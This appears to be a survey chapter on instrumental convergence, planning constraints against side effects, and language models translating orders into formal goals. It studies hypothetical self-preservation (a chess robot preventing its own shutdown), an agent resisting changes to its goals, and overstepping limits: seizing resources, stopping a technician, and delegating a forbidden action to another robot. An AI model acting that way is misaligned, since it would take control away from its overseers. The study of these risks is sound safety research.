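The robot that blocks its switch has staying on as an *instrumental goal*, one it pursues only because it helps with another goal. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain instrumental goals. He calls these drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless a designer explicitly counteracts them.

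*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk about the paper, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Its example is a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play if somebody switches it off, so it will act to prevent this. More time, space, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so it will try to acquire them. If improving its own program would help, it will treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the example to breaking into computers for more computing power and robbing banks for money to spend on chess books and tutors.

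This definition includes the outcome and search conditions, and the treatment of barriers adds renewal. But unlike the laboratory robot, the chess robot has a goal with no end point, a model that includes its own switch and program, and actions that extend well beyond the chessboard. An ordinary chess program searches thousands of positions for a win, but it considers only legal moves and cannot rob a bank because it has no way of representing one.

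Omohundro therefore needs a further argument that different designs will end up alike. He appeals to a theorem from economics that others can exploit an agent unless it behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values it assigns to outcomes. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles and pay for every trip. He argues that a system that can improve itself will remove such weaknesses and so come closer to maximizing expected utility.

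Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the conclusion as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some instrumental values would increase the chances of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

- self-preservation;
- preserving the content of one's final goals;
- improving one's own reasoning and knowledge;
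- better technology;
- acquiring resources.

Protecting a goal from change would conflict with people's ability to withdraw an order. If a robot's only final goal is a closed door, and it predicts that dropping this goal would leave the door open, it has a reason to stop a technician from changing the goal. In GOAL this reason does not arise by default, because drop(φ) edits the goal base and the agent's goals are not about the goal base. To protect its goals, the agent would need a model of them and a way to plan with that model.

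Bostrom is more cautious than Omohundro about exploitation. An agent that does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit it, or that refuses all bets, may lose little by having some incoherent beliefs, and may even save effort. This weakens the argument that every design must turn into a utility maximizer. An AgentSpeak agent with inconsistent plans will not repair them unless it has a plan for doing so.

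#### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom argues that whether a goal that can be finished avoids the problem depends on how the agent decides to stop. In a footnote, he considers an agent with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. If it maximizes expected utility, it could make them and then use extra resources to check that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never stops.

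Suppose a closed door is worth 100 and the laboratory robot is 90% sure that the door is closed. If a first check, followed by closing the door when necessary, raises this to 99%, it adds 9 to the expected value. If a second raises it to 99.9%, it adds 0.9. The robot checks once and stops if each check also subtracts 1 from that value, but keeps checking if checks subtract nothing.

With the achievement goal A(s, f), the robot has no reason to check anything once it believes s, so it needs no more resources. The same order, "get the door closed", therefore leads to a brief effort if success is a test the robot can pass, and to an endless one if success is a probability it tries to raise.

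### Two mathematical versions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the claim about resources into theorems. An agent acts in a universe of separate regions, and what it can do in each region depends on the resources it allocates there. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it chooses the best of all feasible strategies. These assumptions correspond to the outcome and search conditions. Nothing goes wrong during execution in this model, so the theorems do not involve renewal.

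An agent is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region has the same value for it. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point produces new ones. The main results are:

- If a cheap lunch is compatible with an optimal strategy, and the agent is indifferent to the region, then at least one optimal strategy interferes there by taking an action that produces resources.
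- If those resources also make possible a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve, then every optimal strategy interferes.
- If the agent does care about the region, every optimal strategy still interferes as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most the agent could lose there.

The freezer is only a rough analogy because cutting the power destroys a resource rather than producing one. A robot that values only a closed door is indifferent to the freezer. If it can also push the door and actions carry no penalty, cutting the power is optimal but not required. If the obstacle is too heavy, every optimal strategy cuts the power. A robot that places some value on the freezer still cuts the power whenever it values the closed door more.

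Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy universe made of bits, in which an agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1. It can burn a bit, which ruins it, to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to change another bit. If the agent is indifferent to one region and there are enough zeros elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If it cares about the region, it turns the bits into ones or burns them. Either way, it changes the region, and a person with other preferences about that region would be unlikely to find them satisfied.

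They describe the theorems as mathematically easy and acknowledge that real systems cannot literally maximize expected utility. The theorems may therefore have little bearing on what a limited algorithm will find. The model also keeps the agent separate from its environment, so it represents self-preservation only crudely. A library agent's feasible strategies are limited to those its recipes can generate, and the results apply only if these include a useful cheap lunch.

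In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, the optimal policy for most reward functions keeps a range of options available. When the agent maximizes its average reward over time, it tends to move towards larger sets of states in which it could end up. The paper is also a chapter of Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

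Suppose the laboratory robot's reward depends only on the state in which it stops, and the staff leave the door alone. If the robot begins by clearing the path, it can end in ten states. If it begins by cutting the power, it can end in eight. Four states can be reached either way, so there are fourteen in all. If each of the fourteen is equally likely to be the best, the robot can still reach the best state in 10 cases out of 14 after clearing the path, and in 8 out of 14 after cutting the power.

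For most goals of this kind, the robot does better to leave the freezer running, because it can stop the freezer later but can't restart it. But if the goal is "door closed" and each action carries a penalty, the robot does better to cut the power. A tendency across many goals therefore doesn't determine which action is optimal for any one goal. *Seeking power* here means keeping options open, which can lead to caution with irreversible actions as well as to taking control from people.

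The proof assumes optimal policies, although a later chapter of the dissertation extends the theory to learned ones. "Most reward functions" refers to a mathematical collection, whereas engineers choose goals deliberately and train systems in particular ways. *Instrumental Convergence?* raises a similar issue with Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown. Any conclusion about what Sia would probably do depends on which desires count as equally likely.

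### Would capable agents cooperate instead?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares report that two critics, Waser and Hall, argue that cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal, so powerful systems would behave ethically. A third critic, Tipler, argues that resources are so abundant that such systems would leave people alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent in their model trades only while trade yields more than taking resources by force. They think this is reasonable to expect of machines not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They also reply that abundant resources elsewhere give an agent no reason to ignore those nearby. It would leave them alone only if collecting them used more resources than it gained. Both replies follow from the model, but they depend on its assumption that the agent looks for the best of all feasible strategies.

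A classical planner with a single goal and no costs counts every sequence of actions that reaches the goal as a solution. An AgentSpeak agent, by contrast, has no way of considering most means. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a critical post on a research project's blog, reads Omohundro as claiming that existing AIs are goal-seeking systems for which the goal always justifies the means. That description fits the planner but would be wrong for AI systems in general.

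Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, is surprised that intelligent people still reject the argument about the chess robot, which he thinks a nine-year-old can follow. The step from "being switched off means no chess" to "avoid being switched off" is simple. Most of the disagreement is about whether a given system has a goal of that form, can represent its own switch, and searches widely enough to find a way to protect it.

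Another proposal is to build agents that *satisfice*, accepting any plan whose expected utility is above a threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea to Herbert Simon in 1956 but doubt that it is safe, because an agent could meet the threshold by building a second, more powerful agent to pursue the goal. A simpler problem arises in the laboratory example, where all six two-action plans leave the door closed, so a robot that accepts any of them may still choose one of the five that stop the freezer.

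## Restricting the means with constraints on the whole run

Most ways of closing the laboratory door in two actions also stop the freezer. A designer could go back to fixed procedures, but the robot could then no longer deal with unforeseen obstacles. The designer could instead keep "door closed" as the goal and restrict the run that leads to it. The robot may then use any means it finds, as long as no step breaks a constraint.

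Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, worked out two such constraints for classical planners. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their examples, a user tells a program to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up. In another, a road robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller in the middle of a busy highway.

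### "Don't disturb" and "restore"

Let s₀ be the state in which the agent receives its order, and s₁, …, sₙ the states after each action of its plan. The two constraints are:

- **dont-disturb(C)**: if C is true in s₀, it is true in all of s₁, …, sₙ.
- **restore(C)**: if C is true in s₀, it is true in sₙ, unless the goal requires C to be false.

Both are weaker than □C because they protect only what is true at the start. If C is "the freezer is on" and the freezer is already off, the robot doesn't have to start it. So dont-disturb constraints can't conflict with one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

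A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's order, so if the program can free disk space only by deleting protected files, it has to refuse. The order takes priority over a restore constraint, however.

To enforce dont-disturb, the planner compares the effects of each action with every constraint before adding the action to the plan. If it finds a conflict, it has four possible responses, which Weld and Etzioni call disavowal, confrontation, evasion and refusal. With the constraint dont-disturb(freezer on) and the action "cut the power", they work as follows:

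- *Disavow*: if the freezer was already off at the start, the action does no further damage, and the planner can add it.
- *Confront*: if the action stops the freezer only under some condition, such as a flat backup battery, the planner makes sure that the condition is false.
- *Evade*: if the constraint contains an "or", as in "the freezer is on or the samples are elsewhere", the planner can have the robot move the samples first.
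- *Refuse*: otherwise, the planner rejects the action and looks for another.

In the laboratory as described, only refusal is possible, so the planner backtracks and finds "clear the path, push the door shut". If the disk program's constraint were "each file exists or is on tape", it could use evasion by archiving a file before deleting it.

Each comparison is quick, taking time that grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The impact on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusal leaves fewer branches to explore, but the planner may have to search much deeper to find a safe plan, or may never stop.

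For restore, the planner works in two phases. It first finds a plan for the goal without considering tidiness, then adds clean-up goals for whatever the plan has disturbed. If it can't achieve a clean-up goal, it drops it and tries the next. With restore(freezer on) as the only constraint, this method can fail in the laboratory. The planner may choose the power cut in the first phase and find in the second that no action can restart the freezer. It then drops the clean-up goal, although pushing the door would have left the freezer running.

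Weld and Etzioni acknowledge this weakness but say it did not arise in the cases they investigated. For example, a program that uncompresses old mail files to search them can easily compress them again. They suggest that tidying is often easy because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. Their evidence consists of such informal cases and an analysis of running time, with no numerical experiments, so we can infer little from it about environments with irreversible actions.

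### Hard constraints and penalties

Planning languages later made constraints on the run part of the problem description. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended the Planning Domain Definition Language so that a plan's validity depends on the whole sequence of states, and not only on the last one. The order to close the door without stopping the freezer becomes:

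```
(:goal (door-closed))
(:constraints (always (freezer-on)))
```

This constraint rules out the one-action plan, cutting the power. Of the six two-action plans that close the door, only "clear the path, push the door shut" remains valid. Four of the seventeen three-action plans also remain, and all four push the door shut. One of them then locks the door, so the technician may want to add `(always (door-unlocked))` as well.

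Adding `freezer-on` to the goal would have the same result here as the `always` constraint, because the robot can't restart the freezer. If it could, a plan that cut the power and then restarted the freezer would end with the door closed and the freezer running, so only the `always` constraint would rule it out.

Other operators set deadlines or the order in which conditions must hold. For instance, `(sometime-before (door-closed) (log-written))` requires the robot to write the log before the door closes. A programmer can also put constraints in the file that describes the environment, where they apply to every directive. Gerevini and Long suggest this for legal rules and operating procedures, which nobody should have to repeat each time.

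PDDL3 also has *preferences*, which a valid plan may violate at a cost. Here is the freezer constraint as a preference with a weight of 5, where `steps` counts the robot's actions:

```
(:constraints (preference cold (always (freezer-on))))
(:metric minimize (+ (steps) (* 5 (is-violated cold))))
```

Cutting the power now costs 6, and clearing the path and pushing costs 2, so an optimal planner chooses the push. But the penalty, like a high action cost, doesn't forbid the power cut, so the planner still cuts the power if the only other method takes seven actions or more. If there is no other method, it cuts the power under the preference but leaves the door open under the hard constraint.

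A penalty of this kind is the same however badly a plan violates the preference. Suppose the laboratory has five freezers. If the programmer writes a single preference that all five stay on, the penalty is the same whether one stops or all of them do. Once one freezer has to stop, keeping the other four on doesn't lower the penalty. The programmer can avoid this by writing a separate preference for each freezer.

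Penalties also add up. In *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2006) compare two plans under preferences with weights of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third preferences scores 11, and one that violates the second and third scores 6, which is better. Three violations of weight 5 would likewise outweigh one of weight 10. A designer who thinks no number of small gains could justify a certain harm therefore needs a hard constraint.

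Planners can use constraints to guide their search as well as to reject plans. Steinmetz et al. (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, studied conditions that must be false throughout a plan. Their planner learns which states inevitably lead to such a condition, so it can abandon those states early. In a large experiment, their techniques often did better than discarding only the states where the condition was true.

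### Goals in temporal logic over finite runs

The operators of PDDL3 are a selection from a more general logic. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi examined what temporal formulas mean when a run has a last state. "Always" then means "until the end of the run", and "eventually" means "at or before the end".

Some familiar goals mean something different on finite runs. The formula □◇closed requires the door to be closed again and again on an infinite run, but only in the last state of a finite one, because no state follows it. The same is true of the equivalent formula for a reactive maintenance goal, □(¬closed → ◇closed). A planner that works from this formula over a single night could leave the door open until the final step.

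De Giacomo and Vardi also show how to write an entire planning problem in this logic. They treat each action as a proposition that is true in the state the action has just produced, much like done(a). With ○ for "in the next state", the formulas for cutting the power include:

- □(○cut → freezer on), which means that the robot can cut the power next only if the freezer is on now;
- □(○cut → ○(freezer off ∧ door closed)), which gives the effects;
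- □(○cut → (log written ≡ ○log written)), which keeps the log unchanged, with similar formulas for the other unaffected features.

Further formulas describe the initial state, allow exactly one action per step and require ◇closed. A plan exists if and only if some finite run satisfies all the formulas. A constraint is one more formula, such as □freezer on, or □¬cut, which forbids the action cut. Gerevini and Long's language can't directly express a constraint on actions like □¬cut because they limited its constraints to states, although they saw value in including actions.

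Checking whether such a set of formulas is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete, and so is planning in the language of STRIPS. Adding temporal constraints therefore doesn't put planning in a harder worst-case complexity class, though it may make particular problems slower to solve.

De Giacomo and Vardi then add regular expressions, which describe patterns of steps, without raising the complexity class. The resulting logic can require a run to have an even number of states, which the original one can't. It can also represent the finite executions of Golog programs when there are finitely many objects. A designer can therefore write a procedure as a constraint, fixing every step or only a few, and have a planner fill in whatever is left open.

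### A harm that nobody listed

Suppose the obstacle in the robot's path is a trolley, and "clear the path" rolls it in front of the fire exit. The technician's constraints protect the freezer and the lock, but she hasn't thought about the exit, so "clear the path, push the door shut" satisfies all of them even though it blocks the exit.

She can add a constraint once she notices the gap, but the list may have others. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes the same difficulty for systems that learn from rewards. The designer has to specify both what matters for the task and how the system should behave in general, and the general behavior is hard to specify fully.

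One response is to minimize change, including changes nobody has listed. A *fluent* is a feature that can change, such as whether the freezer is on. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a *fluent side effect* as a fluent that the plan leaves different from its initial value although the goal did not call for the change. A *fluent-preserving* plan has as few of these side effects as possible.

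To apply this to the trolley example, suppose the programmer adds the exit to the model as a sixth feature, and the robot can park the trolley in a storeroom. Parking it there clears the path without blocking the exit but costs 2 instead of 1.

| Plan | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| cut the power | 1 | freezer off |
| clear the path, push the door shut | 2 | path clear, exit blocked |
| park the trolley, push the door shut | 3 | path clear |

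Counting changes rules out the second plan but leaves the other two tied, because a stopped freezer and a clear path each count as one change. Adding the hard constraint on the freezer leaves only the third plan. The robot then leaves the exit alone, although nobody told it to. Klassen and colleagues note that a designer could also give some features more weight, but then somebody has to know which features matter.

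Their main proposal is to judge side effects by what other people and machines can still do afterwards. A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't reach it afterwards. It has a *policy side effect* if the other agent's existing way of reaching the goal no longer works. If the trolley is too heavy for a technician to move, she can no longer leave by the fire exit, which is a goal side effect. If she can push it aside, she can still leave, but her plan of walking straight out fails, which is only a policy side effect. The delay could still matter in a fire.

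The planner gives each blocked goal or policy a weight and looks for the plan with the lowest total weight. Klassen and colleagues find this plan by translating the problem into ordinary planning with costs. For goal side effects, the translated plan first reaches the robot's own goal and saves a copy of the resulting state. It then simulates the other agents pursuing their goals one at a time, resetting to the saved state after each attempt and adding the weight of any goal it gives up on to the total.

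In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on the ground. Animals can't cross the oil, but the truck can clean up to three cells.

| Way of planning | Features changed | Animal goals blocked, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 17 | 3 |
| fluent-preserving | 13 | 3 |
| goal-preserving | not reported | 1 |

Making fewer changes therefore didn't help the animals. In another problem, the fluent-preserving plan made two changes instead of six but blocked a goal that was still achievable under the ordinary plan.

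Across the twelve test problems, goal-preserving plans blocked one goal, the one in the truck example. Ordinary plans blocked goals in only five of the twelve, and three of those five were versions of one problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects, so the improvement rests on few cases. Goal-preserving plans also took longer to compute, 14 to 97 seconds instead of about half a second.

This method still needs a list, but it lists goals that others might have instead of harms. The list could in principle include every possible goal. Klassen and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, a robot may disrupt goals that are missing from the list in order to preserve those on it. They also consider only what others can do once the robot has finished, so a blocked exit doesn't count if the robot moves the trolley away before the end.

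### Asking which features may change

The robot could instead ask the user what it may change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), divide the features into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent treats a feature it is unsure about as forbidden until the user gives permission. This reverses the usual default, under which a planner may change anything that no constraint protects.

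Zhang and colleagues have the agent ask only about *relevant* features, because an agent that asked about everything would be tedious. A feature is relevant if the best course of action would change it under some set of answers. Suppose the technician has said only that the door may change. If she allowed everything, the robot would cut the power, so the freezer is relevant. If she protected the freezer, the robot would clear the path and push, so the path and the exit are relevant. If she protected the exit too, the robot would park the trolley. No set of answers makes it worthwhile to lock the door or write the log, so the robot doesn't ask about either.

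Sometimes the agent may ask about only a few features. The *maximum regret* of a question is the most the agent could lose, over all possible answers, by asking it instead of a better one. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the question with the smallest maximum regret. They tested it in 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid, where the robot didn't know which of ten carpets it was allowed to dirty. The algorithm always found a question as good as an exhaustive search did, and in less time. A simpler method, which adds one promising group of features at a time, did nearly as well when few features were relevant, but did worse when there were many to choose from.

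In those trials, the robot always started with a safe route. The laboratory robot doesn't have one, because every way of closing the door changes the freezer or the path. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) deal with this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Their agent tries to ask as few questions as possible before it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. If the technician allows the path to change, the robot can park the trolley and push, with no further questions. If she refuses, it asks about the freezer. If she refuses that too, the robot has proved that it can't close the door safely.

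Under this default, the exit is safe even if nobody mentions it, as long as the model includes it. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) criticizes earlier methods for assuming that the agent's description of states already has all the necessary features. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. They suggest that planning researchers have overlooked side effects partly because people design planning models by hand for particular tasks, often without symbols for anything else.

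Some harms are also easy to leave out because they aren't physical. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith study unintended changes to what others know or believe in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*. If a closed door normally means the laboratory is empty, the robot may mislead a colleague by closing it while someone is still inside. A model with features only for the door, the freezer and the exit could not represent this harm.

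### The robot's own acts and other people's

"Don't stop the freezer" and "make sure the freezer doesn't stop" rule out the same plans if only the robot can change things. They differ if a technician can also switch the freezer off, perhaps to defrost it.

| Encoding | If the robot considers cutting the power | If the technician is about to switch the freezer off |
|---|---|---|
| □¬done(cut) | it may not | it has no reason to interfere |
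| □¬(freezer on ∧ ○(robot acted ∧ freezer off)) | it may not | it has no reason to interfere |
| □freezer on | it may not | it has a reason to stop her |
| M(freezer on), reactive | it may | it waits, then restarts the freezer if it can |

The first formula forbids a single action. The second forbids any robot action that turns the freezer off, including actions that a programmer adds later. The model therefore has to record who caused each change, which it does with the proposition "robot acted". The third formula doesn't mention the robot, so if the robot can predict what the technician will do, the formula gives its planner the same reason to lock her out as a proactive maintenance goal would.

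Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb falls between the second and third rows. Their formal definition requires the condition to stay true in every state, no matter who might change it, while their planner checks only the effects of the agent's own actions. The two agree under the assumptions of classical planning, but a programmer who uses the constraint in a shared laboratory has to choose between them.

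Methods that penalize change have a similar problem. Klassen and colleagues quote a warning from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) that an agent penalized for any distance from the initial state would resist changes from every source, including other agents. To avoid this, the penalty has to compare the actual state with what would have happened without the agent.

Weld and Etzioni considered adding an argument to the constraint to specify whose actions it covers. If the argument is *self*, the agent restricts only its own behaviour. If it is *Sam*, the agent also tries to prevent violations by Sam, and if it is *everyone*, the agent tries to prevent violations by anybody. They call an agent that prevents people from harming themselves *vigilant*, and see a primitive form of vigilance in a computer that prompts you to confirm before it deletes all your files.

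They had several doubts about going further. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to achieve, so it may undo something they did on purpose, or tidy up while they are still working. They expected users to find vigilance extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also spend all its time looking for preventable dangers and neglect useful work.

Restricting only the robot's own acts avoids these problems but leaves out the second half of Asimov's rule, about harm through inaction. If the freezer's plug works loose while the robot is next to it, the robot has no reason to push it back in. The restriction also has a loophole when agents can give each other orders. The robot could send the goal "door closed" to a second robot whose library contains the power cut, and the freezer would stop without any forbidden action by the first. To close the loophole, the designer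 has to decide which consequences of a message count as the sender's own doing.

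## How language-model systems read instructions

In the languages described so far, a programmer chooses the formula for an order such as "Keep the freezer running until the log is written". A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can also do this, translating the order into a formal goal for a planner. The technician can then inspect the goal before the robot moves. If the model chooses actions directly, without producing a formula, she can only compare her order with what the robot does.

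### One sentence, two translations

*What to Do and How to Do It* (Dzifcak, Scheutz, Baral and Schermerhorn, 2009), which predates today's language models, translates an instruction to a robot into both a goal, which specifies what should become true, and a script of actions. It uses a grammar in which each word contributes a piece of a logical formula. The pieces combine to express the goal in temporal logic and the script in dynamic logic. The robot can then carry out the script and use the goal to check the result, much as an agent with Goal(s, P, f) does.

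*Understanding Natural Language in Context* (2022) makes the same division with learned translators. One GPT-2 language model predicts goal predicates, such as "sliced tomato, on countertop". A second predicts a plan template, a sequence of action types with the types of object they apply to. The system turns the template into constraints on which action the planner may take at each position in the plan.

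For "Close the door", the first translation would be "door closed" and the second might be "clear the path, push the door". The template rules out cutting the power, which the goal alone would allow. But it has the same weakness as a fixed procedure. If the second model predicts the wrong template, the planner may find no plan even though the robot could easily have closed the door.

### From city streets to temporal logic

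Most later translators produce only a goal. Lang2LTL, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, built for robot navigation, works in three steps. Take the order "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank":

1. A language model picks out the phrases that refer to places, "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
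2. The system matches each phrase to an entry in a map database and replaces it with a letter, which gives "Go to A, but only after visiting B".
3. A second model translates the shortened sentence into ◇A ∧ (¬A U B), and the system puts the places back.

The letters let the translator work in a new city, because it only has to learn the pattern of the sentence. The first two steps were each about 98% accurate. Across 21 new cities, the whole system produced the right formula for 81.83% of commands.

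As in the STRIPS formula for pushing a box, the verb disappears, and the proposition A is true whenever the robot is close enough to the store, however it got there. The designers, not the language model, made the order about a state by choosing a target language whose basic propositions describe where the robot is.

Liu and colleagues also tested how well the translator generalized. It did well on new wordings of familiar formulas, worse on new formulas built from familiar templates, and worst on templates missing from its training data. They sorted the mistakes of their fine-tuned models (those given extra training on this task) into five classes. In one class, the model produced a recognizable formula of the wrong type, as it would if it translated an order to visit a place as an order to avoid it. The most common mistake was a grammatical formula that fitted none of the known templates.

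A test on a four-legged robot in two indoor environments compared Lang2LTL, which encodes commands declaratively, with Code as Policies, in which a language model encodes them procedurally as a Python program. Lang2LTL handled 52 commands correctly, including 12 that were impossible to satisfy, such as "Go to the counter, but never visit the counter". For these, its planner detected the contradiction and stopped. Code as Policies produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of the 52, even though its programs could call a ready-made navigation function. It often failed on commands that specified a sequence or an exact number of visits.

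The comparison favours Lang2LTL somewhat, because it covers only the 52 commands that Lang2LTL translated correctly. Lang2LTL mistranslated six other commands in the full lists, and Code as Policies succeeded on two of them. One of the two was "visit counter at least six times", which is easy to write as a loop but went beyond the formulas Lang2LTL was trained on.

### Goals that a planner can solve but nobody requested

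A planner works on whatever goal it receives, so finding a plan doesn't prove that the instruction was translated correctly. If a model turns "Close the door and write the log" into the goal "log written", the planner can return a valid plan that may leave the door open. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens with problem files in PDDL, the planning language introduced earlier.

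Different formulas can describe the same goal, so comparing the text of two files is not enough. In the laboratory, "door locked" and "door locked and door closed" have the same goal states, since an open door cannot be locked. Planetarium therefore expands each goal to include every fact that holds in all its reachable goal states. It then converts the files into graphs of objects and facts and checks whether the graphs match.

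The benchmark has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and problem files, drawn from three standard planning puzzles. A program could parse 96.1% of the files written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. Fine-tuning raised the best open model to 34.2%.

In many of the failures, the models added declarations of object types that the puzzles didn't use, an error that has little to do with understanding the order. They apparently did this because similar files in their training data contain such declarations, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored them. The benchmark also can't show whether models mistake a maintenance goal or a procedure for another type of goal, because every description in it specifies a final state.

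### Orders that no final state can express

A system that translates orders into PDDL goals needs to recognize orders it cannot express. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this with 90 goals, most for testing video games. Employees of their company wrote the goals, and more than half came from people who had never written PDDL. A correct translation existed for 45 of the goals, and for the rest the right response was to explain that the goal could not be expressed.

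Several of the inexpressible goals belong to types that this report has already distinguished:

| Test goal | What a final state leaves out |
|---|---|
| "keep the game playing for 60 minutes in a row" | a condition to maintain |
| "jump ten times" | actions to perform and count |
| "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" | the means |
| "Eliminate two bots within a 10 seconds time interval" | a deadline |
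| "Verify you can't build research level 8 before building research level 6" | a claim about every possible order of events |

Some of these limits come from the particular game model. If the designer added a count of the player's jumps to the model, "jump ten times" would change from a procedural goal to a declarative one: a state in which the count is ten.

The six models, all from 2025, were right on 92% to 96% of the goals. Each produced a formula for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals (roughly 4% to 9%). Any such formula has to leave something out, and for a goal like the hour of play, it would replace a condition to maintain with a state to reach. Balyo and colleagues don't list which goals the models got wrong, so the number of these replacements is unknown.

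The low rate also depends on the prompt. An earlier version led the models to write formulas for many goals that have no correct formula. The researchers reduced these errors by stating in the prompt that some goals cannot be expressed and explaining why. A designer who asks a model for a PDDL goal without this warning should therefore expect to get one even when PDDL cannot express the instruction.

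A translation counted as correct can still lose part of an order. The list of translatable goals includes "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible". A goal clause can require the 40,000 resources, but "as fast as possible" ranks plans and belongs in the costs.

### Small errors that change the type of goal

Temporal logic can express most of what PDDL goals leave out, but there are more ways to get a formula wrong. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a translator on more than 200,000 requirements from thirteen fields, including robotics and medical devices. The translator's formulas were equivalent to the reference formulas in 27.8% of test cases, compared with 12.9% to 15.4% for three general-purpose models from 2024 given five examples in the prompt.

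The system also passes each formula through a logic checker, which rejects formulas that no run could satisfy and formulas that every run satisfies. Parsing and this check together caught only 28.4% of the errors. The other 71.6% were well-formed requirements with the wrong meaning, and they made up about half of all the translations in the test.

Quansah and Bonnah sorted 100 of these undetected errors by hand. In 41 the model had misplaced an operator's scope, meaning the part of the formula to which the operator applies. In 28 it had confused "until" with one of two similar operators. Other studies have found related mistakes:

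- *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, gives an example in which GPT-4o left out "eventually". In another, the model treated "unless" as a simple negation, when the requirement meant "until a condition occurs".
- *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports 18 cases of a missing temporal operator and 6 of a misused operator among its incorrect formulas. Omitted phrases were commoner, with 32 cases.
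- *ReasonSTL* (2026) examined 75 errors by GPT-5.4 in a logic for continuously measured signals. In 40% of them, the model invented an event. It read "rises above" as the moment of crossing a threshold, although the requirement concerned any time spent above it.

Each mistake looks minor, but in the laboratory each could give the robot a different kind of goal.

| Intended goal | Mistake | Goal the robot receives | Possible result |
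|---|---|---|---|
| □ freezer on | missing operator | freezer on | the robot stops the freezer after the first state |
| □(open → ◇closed) | wrong scope | □open → ◇closed | the robot closes the door once and never again |
| closed U log written | weak until | closed W log written | nobody writes the log |
| write the log while the freezer is too warm | event instead of state | write the log when the freezer becomes too warm | the robot ignores a freezer that was too warm from the start |

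The formula in the first row has no temporal operator, so it applies only to the present state. The freezer is already running when the order arrives, which means the robot has satisfied the goal before doing anything.

In the second row, moving a bracket turns a maintenance goal into an achievement goal. The faulty formula fails only if the door is open in every state. Closing the door once is enough to satisfy it, so it is equivalent to ◇closed.

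The third row, weak until (written φ W ψ), does the opposite. It allows φ to continue forever without ψ coming true, so it keeps the requirement to maintain φ but drops the requirement to reach ψ. Sometimes the speaker means the weak version. For example, someone who says "Keep the door closed until the inspector comes" is not usually telling the robot to fetch the inspector.

The last row resembles the difference Žarnić draws between producing a state and seeing to it that the state holds.

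All four faulty goals are true on some runs and false on others, so a tool that checks only for contradictions and empty requirements would accept them. None of the error counts separates out direct swaps between "always" and "eventually", so the share of translations that change the type of goal is still unknown. The counts do show that the mistakes needed to change a goal's type occur, including in a 2026 model.

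A language model can write grammatical formulas that have the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricted a 12-billion-parameter model's output to grammatical formulas and added relevant examples to its prompt. Valid syntax rose from 51.4% to 92.8%, and correct meaning from 31.4% to 67.1%, which left about a quarter of the formulas grammatical but wrong.

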